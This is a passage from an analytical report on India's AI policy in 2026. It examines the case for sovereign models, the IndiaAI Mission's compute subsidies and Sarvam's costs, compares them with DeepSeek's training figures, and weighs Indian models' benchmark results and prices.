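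He mainly suggests that India develop advanced packaging rather than an Indian rival to Nvidia. Advanced packaging places processor and memory chips very close together, often in stacks, so that data travels less far. India could begin with interposers, the components that connect the chips, because they need only an older and simpler manufacturing process. American export controls mostly cover chipmaking machines, design software and finished AI chips, so packaging would be less exposed to them.

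The example to follow is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. ASML has leverage because the whole industry depends on it, even though it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers itself. Packaging could give India some of the same leverage, though India would still need processors designed and made elsewhere. But Bhandari recommends interposers partly because India could easily build the plants. Other countries could presumably do so too, and a component that many countries make gives none of them much power. ASML, by contrast, spent many years solving a problem that most of the industry thought too hard.

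### From sovereignty to strategic autonomy

Krishnan's vocabulary changed over 2026. In February he told NDTV that India needed "sovereignty in every stack", by which he seems to have meant every layer of the technology, from data centres to applications. He also called BharatGen fully sovereign because the government pays for all of it and a not-for-profit body runs it. By that standard, a project with Indian funding and an Indian institution behind it can be sovereign even if it uses foreign chips.

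Krishnan used his strongest wording on 13 July, less than two weeks after Fable 5 returned. At the launch of a report on cyber threats to banks and payment systems, he said there was "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in AI, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). On 4 August, he said that "the appropriate term would be strategic autonomy" rather than sovereignty. Rediff reported that he meant having enough domestic capability in key parts of AI and not relying too much on any one source, while remaining in trusted global supply chains.

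The new term implies that foreign suppliers will still be able to cut India off from some technology. India will keep buying processors and using foreign models, but will try to ensure that no single supplier's withdrawal does serious damage. This goal is more realistic than sovereignty in every layer, but it is harder to check whether India has met it, because Krishnan has not said how much capability is enough or which parts are key.

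But Krishnan still believed in self-sufficiency. In December 2025 he told CSIS that supply chains needed redundancy so that countries did not depend too much on "any one geography", and in the February interview he asked for sovereign capacity only in "some areas". PIB had already said in a February document that indigenous AI "safeguards strategic autonomy".

Amit Shukla had offered a clearer standard in May. He said sovereignty did not require building everything from scratch, and an alliance of countries could develop shared infrastructure, provided nobody could switch it off without India's consent. A jointly owned French and Indian model might meet that standard, but an Indian application running on an American service would not.

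Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, thinks autonomy is the wrong goal. IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026), published the day after Krishnan's speech, summarises an article in which she argued that AI is too interconnected for any country to escape dependence. She thinks India should seek "strategic agency", the ability to influence standards and make choices "that others must take seriously". She recommends partnerships with several European countries for research and manufacturing, with Singapore for regulation and with the Gulf states for capital and energy. She also rejects the idea that access to world markets makes domestic capability unnecessary.

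In practice Rao and Krishnan want much the same things, since both hope India will become an indispensable part of the global AI industry, but they differ on what would count as success. A modest language model that only Indians use could increase India's autonomy by keeping a public service running during a cutoff, but it would give other governments little reason to take India's choices seriously.

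### Keeping foreign models out of critical sectors

The government may soon turn this argument into a rule. Unnamed officials told Business Standard in November 2026 that the government was likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors such as defence and aerospace. It might ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models and agents completely. Officials had also asked sectors developing their own air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, to consider using models from the IndiaAI Mission.

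One official said that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models, but cited no test. If that is right, a department that replaced the best foreign models with Indian ones would lose at least a fifth of their capability. The loss could matter most in cybersecurity, where, as Krishnan said in July, AI helps defenders as well as attackers. But the US government has been most willing to restrict models with strong hacking skills, so a department that relied on one could lose access to it in a crisis.

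Krishnan's argument directly justifies the proposed rule for hosted services. The rule is harder to justify for air-gapped systems if it also covers foreign open-weight models, because nobody abroad can switch off a model downloaded to an isolated network, and the model cannot send data out. A defence ministry might still refuse to use such a model because it cannot know what the developer trained the model to do, but that is a concern about trust rather than a kill switch.

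## Cost, and whether to build models or adapt existing ones

Krishnan's third reason for building Indian models is that India can afford them. He told CSIS that the IndiaAI Mission had an approach to building models "relatively inexpensively to suit local conditions", which he hoped to share with other developing countries. He has cited DeepSeek as a sign that AI development can cost less than people once believed, and he argues that small models are often enough. He is largely right about the cost to the state. But Indian companies can download many capable models for free, so even an Indian model that is cheap to build has to offer something those models don't.

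### Subsidising users instead of data centres

The ministry first considered subsidising new data centres. Krishnan told CSIS that the ministry decided this would be "a limiting factor" and chose to support demand instead. Private companies buy the processors and rent them out at an agreed price, and the government pays part of the rent for start-ups, researchers and students. He described this to Choudhury and Tripathi as "relatively capital-light", which is true for the government. The companies take the risk that their processors will sit idle, and Krishnan acknowledged that the industry had raised some issues with the arrangement.

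At the AI Impact Summit he said that an hour on a processor cost around $0.65 in India and $2.50 to $3 internationally, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. He described the Indian price as both "nearly one-third" and "roughly one-fourth" of the global price, but his dollar figures put it at 22 to 26%, which is closer to a quarter.

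But he was probably comparing different processors. In the government's May 2025 tender, which PIB published, the lowest bids for one Nvidia H100 were ₹134 to ₹153 an hour, depending on the length of the rental. The standard 40% subsidy lowers that to between ₹80 and ₹92, or about $1 at the late-2025 rate of roughly 88 rupees to the dollar. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* also gives a price of under ₹100 after the subsidy. So "one-third" is about right for an H100. The $0.65 is more likely an average that includes weaker chips such as Nvidia's L4, for which one company bid ₹29.

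Much of the discount comes from the subsidy, which taxpayers pay for. Without it, an H100 in India cost between 50% and 70% of the world price Krishnan gave, a smaller saving than he described.

### What Sarvam's computing cost

At these prices, Sarvam's allocation of 4,096 H100s for six months cost a total of ₹246.71 crore, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*. The usual unit for such bills is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one AI processor.

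- Six months is about 4,380 hours, so 4,096 processors provide some 17.9 million GPU-hours.
- ₹246.71 crore divided by 17.9 million is about ₹138 per GPU-hour, which is within the range of the May 2025 bids.
- ₹98.68 crore is 40% of the bill, which leaves ₹148 crore for somebody else to pay.

It is unclear whether Sarvam paid the rest. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* repeated a Moneycontrol report that the government would cover all the computing costs of training foundation models, and that the 40% rate applied only to other work, such as running finished models. But the same article gave Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore, without explaining how that figure fits with full coverage.

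PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the government's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, almost exactly the full cost. Not all of this support was a gift. IndiaAI had told applicants to expect grants or computing credits at first and equity-based funding later, and Sarvam's leaders described their support as an equity-based investment, according to Elets eGov. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that the government received compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must later turn into shares, and expected them to become a stake of 1 to 2%.

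The government most likely treated 40% of the bill as a subsidy and took debentures for the other 60%. The size of the stake can't confirm this inference, because at Sarvam's valuation of about $1.5 billion, the 60% share (₹148 crore) would buy 1.1% of the company and the full ₹246.71 crore would buy 1.9%, and both fit the reported range.

### The other grants, and the scale of the competition

The government has divided its money very unevenly. Entrepreneur India gives the allocations for three of the developers chosen in September 2025. The last column below shows how much H100 time each sum would buy at Sarvam's price if the developer spent all of it on computing.

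| Developer | Support (₹ crore) | About, in US dollars | Equivalent GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BharatGen | 988.6 | 112 million | 72 million |
| Sarvam AI | 246.7 | 28 million | 18 million |
| Fractal Analytics | 34.58 | 3.9 million | 2.5 million |
| Tech Mahindra | 1.06 | 120,000 | 77,000 |

Tech Mahindra's grant would pay to rent 64 processors for about 50 days. That is plenty for adapting a model to Hindi dialects but very little for training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

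BharatGen's grant is large for the programme but tiny by the standards of the American companies. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, more than 4,000 times the grant. That comparison overstates the gap in training budgets, because the data centres will also serve customers. When asked about the $500 billion, Krishnan said that such investments come mostly from private companies and are not confined to one country. He pointed to about $70 billion that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had announced for India. Those companies' data centres in India may give Indian developers more processors to rent, but the investment doesn't pay for Indian models.

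State support also covers only part of a developer's costs. A company with free computing must still pay its engineers and prepare its data, so a model that costs the government little may still be expensive to build. Telecom Live's *AI mission startups face funding gap* reports that Sarvam recently raised $234 million from investors, more than eight times the value of its computing support, while most of the other selected start-ups have raised only a fraction of that amount.

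### What DeepSeek's figure left out

The best-known evidence that models can be built cheaply is the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. According to its technical report, the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the processors, which the calculation treated as rented.

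Sarvam's allocation suggests how much such a figure can leave out. It was more than six times the processor time that DeepSeek reported, although Sarvam was training smaller models. The computing needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. Sarvam's larger model uses 10.3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 12 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek's uses 37 billion and trained on 14.8 trillion. Training Sarvam's larger model therefore needed less than a quarter of the computing, or about 630,000 GPU-hours at DeepSeek's speed.

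That is under 4% of what the government provided. DeepSeek's engineers were unusually efficient, but even at a third of their speed the run would have used only about a tenth of the allocation. Sarvam also had a second model to train, and it must have spent a good deal of time on experiments, data preparation and reinforcement learning. Some processors may have been idle. As Krishnan says, DeepSeek showed that a final training run can be cheap, but a country without DeepSeek's experience also has to pay to acquire it.

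### Whether the money should go elsewhere

"Foundation models are not the best use of your money," Nandan Nilekani of Infosys said in December 2024, according to Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024). He wanted India to spend such a sum on computing infrastructure, with Indian companies using existing models to build applications for health, education and government.

He was answering Manish Gupta, the director of Google Research India, who had pointed out that Nilekani built Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, by starting with foundations rather than use cases. Gupta was arguing against his employer's commercial interest, since Google sells models. But the analogy is weak because India can download a language model from a foreign company, whereas it could not have downloaded a finished identity system for a billion people.

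Nilekani's figure of $50 billion now looks far too high. The whole IndiaAI Mission costs about a fortieth of that, and Sarvam's computing costs less than a thousandth. But his argument about priorities doesn't depend on the figure, because ₹988.6 crore could pay for a great deal of original text and speech in Indian languages.

He repeated his view in August 2026 with a different emphasis. According to Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026), he now expects bigger models, computing power and data centres to become commodities, with more of the value in applications. If he is right, his earlier advice to spend the money on computing also looks doubtful. Even a cheap commodity can be withheld, and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) cites the American order of June against his position.

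Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, makes a related argument but takes dependence more seriously. She would judge AI by its usefulness to people in India and have the country manage its dependence on foreign technology rather than try to end it. On this view, a state health department should choose whichever model answers patients best and protect itself with a second supplier or a downloaded copy of the model. This is close to what Krishnan now calls strategic autonomy, but it gives no special weight to where a developer trained the model.

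Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI search company Perplexity, gave the most direct reply to Nilekani. In January 2025 he wrote that Nilekani was wrong to push Indians to ignore model-training skills, and that India had to learn both to train models and to build on them. He said he had made the same mistake at Perplexity by assuming training would cost too much.

Srinivas has the stronger argument about skills, since people learn to train models mainly by training them. His argument could justify paying for a model even if nobody ends up using it. But it supports backing a few capable teams with enough processors, whereas India selected twelve developers, at least one of which received very little support.

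### Krishnan's middle position

Krishnan agrees with Nilekani about applications. He told CSIS that Indian start-ups "have the real chance to compete globally" there, and he has called for India to become the world's use-case capital for AI, a phrase he shares with Nilekani. Storyboard18 reported that at an event on 30 January 2026 he asked, "Why are we so obsessed with the generative AI part?" and said that models for specific tasks can often do more for healthcare, education, manufacturing or agriculture than large ones. Unlike Nilekani, he also wants the state to pay for some models.

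Krishnan's preference for small models is a weaker argument for that spending than it seems. A company can make a small model for hospitals cheaply by adapting an open-weight model. Training from scratch makes more sense where no suitable base model exists, as may be true of NeuroDX's model for brain recordings. The funding also doesn't match his preference, since BharatGen, which aims for a trillion parameters, received more than 28 times as much as Fractal.

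Some developers also think that small models are not enough. Business Standard reported in November that Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing, work that it says small models cannot do. If Sarvam is right, India will need large models for the abilities it would miss most in a cutoff, and these will cost far more than ₹246 crore.

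### Krishnan's own test: performance

Krishnan expects an Indian foundation model to compete globally on usability, performance and price. This is a demanding standard, and so far Indian models meet it only on price.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In April 2026, its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points and the smaller one 12. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam adapted from a Mistral model, scored 8. The models Sarvam trained from scratch thus did better than the one it adapted, but the comparison is unfair to adaptation because Sarvam-M was almost a year old by then. A company that adapted one of the best open-weight models of 2026 would start well above 18.

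The rank of Sarvam's larger model varies widely by test. ApX, a site that tracks models, ranks it first on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 90.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it ranks 69th with 78.7%. On the Artificial Analysis index, it ranks 273rd with a listed score of 0.09, presumably 9 points on a later and harder version of the index. Most good models now score close to the maximum on MMLU, so a high rank there is weak evidence that a model can write software or complete a long task.

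These results help explain an official's claim to Business Standard that some Indian models have "up to 80 per cent" of frontier capacity. On MMLU or GPQA, the claim would be about right, or even too low. But both tests offer four possible answers per question, so a model could score about 25% by guessing, which wouldn't mean it had a quarter of the leaders' ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, where the leading models score several times as much as Sarvam's, the claim would be far too high. The official may have had a narrower task in mind, such as speech in Indian languages. Without a named test, the figure is no basis for deciding which models a defence ministry should use.

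Sarvam has since improved its model. The version it released on 22 November averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, up from 42.6, according to 葉 (2026) in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. Kanchwala reported in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam compares the new version with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite is Google's budget line, so Sarvam seems to be competing for customers who want a cheap and adequate model. That is a sensible market for Sarvam, but such models are some way behind the frontier.

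### Price, usability and adoption

The Indian models do very well on price. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) found in August that two of the 257 models on sale worldwide were built in India, and that the cheapest model was also the weakest. Sarvam has since cut its price, and the new version costs ₹25 (under 30 cents) per million output tokens. 葉 puts the blended price, which averages input and output, at $0.15 per million tokens, down from $0.44, while Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* lists $0.04 for the larger model. These figures may differ because the sources weight input and output differently or recorded prices at different times.

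Sarvam's price is low partly because its model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. But Sarvam also didn't have to pay the full cost of training in cash, while a foreign competitor usually has to recover its training costs from customers. The low price is therefore only partly evidence that Indian developers are more efficient.

The new model is also easier to use. A compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a bank or government office could run it on its own premises. It can also handle 160,000 tokens at once. These features suit the organisations that Krishnan's argument about dependence mainly concerns.

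But few people in India seem to have switched. Business Today reported that almost all of the country's AI work runs on American and Chinese models. Sarvam's best-documented customers are public bodies. For example, the authority that runs Aadhaar is working with Sarvam on a ten-language system for voice services and fraud alerts, which will run on the authority's own computers. Government contracts like this could keep a domestic developer in business, but they don't show that its models can compete globally, especially if officials start telling departments to avoid foreign ones.

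Critics have accused Sarvam of abandoning its original purpose by selling access to foreign models through Token Factory. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that running other companies' models does not conflict with training Sarvam's own. He is probably right, and the service suggests that Sarvam's customers want both kinds of model.

Krishnan made his boldest statement on competitiveness while launching Avataar's video generator, Varya, when he said that India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature". He was speaking about India's potential, and about a type of model where a small company can still find a niche. The Pioneer's headline in June gave the broader claim that India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models.

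Even for video, the evidence at the launch was about cost. Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, said that ₹100 would buy 211 seconds of video and that Varya needed 4 processing steps where other models needed 50. He called it 10 times more efficient than leading models at one point and 27 times cheaper at another. A small shop that can't afford a film crew may care more about those numbers than about picture quality. But they don't show whether Varya's videos are as good as those of its foreign competitors, as they would have to be for Varya to be second to nobody.
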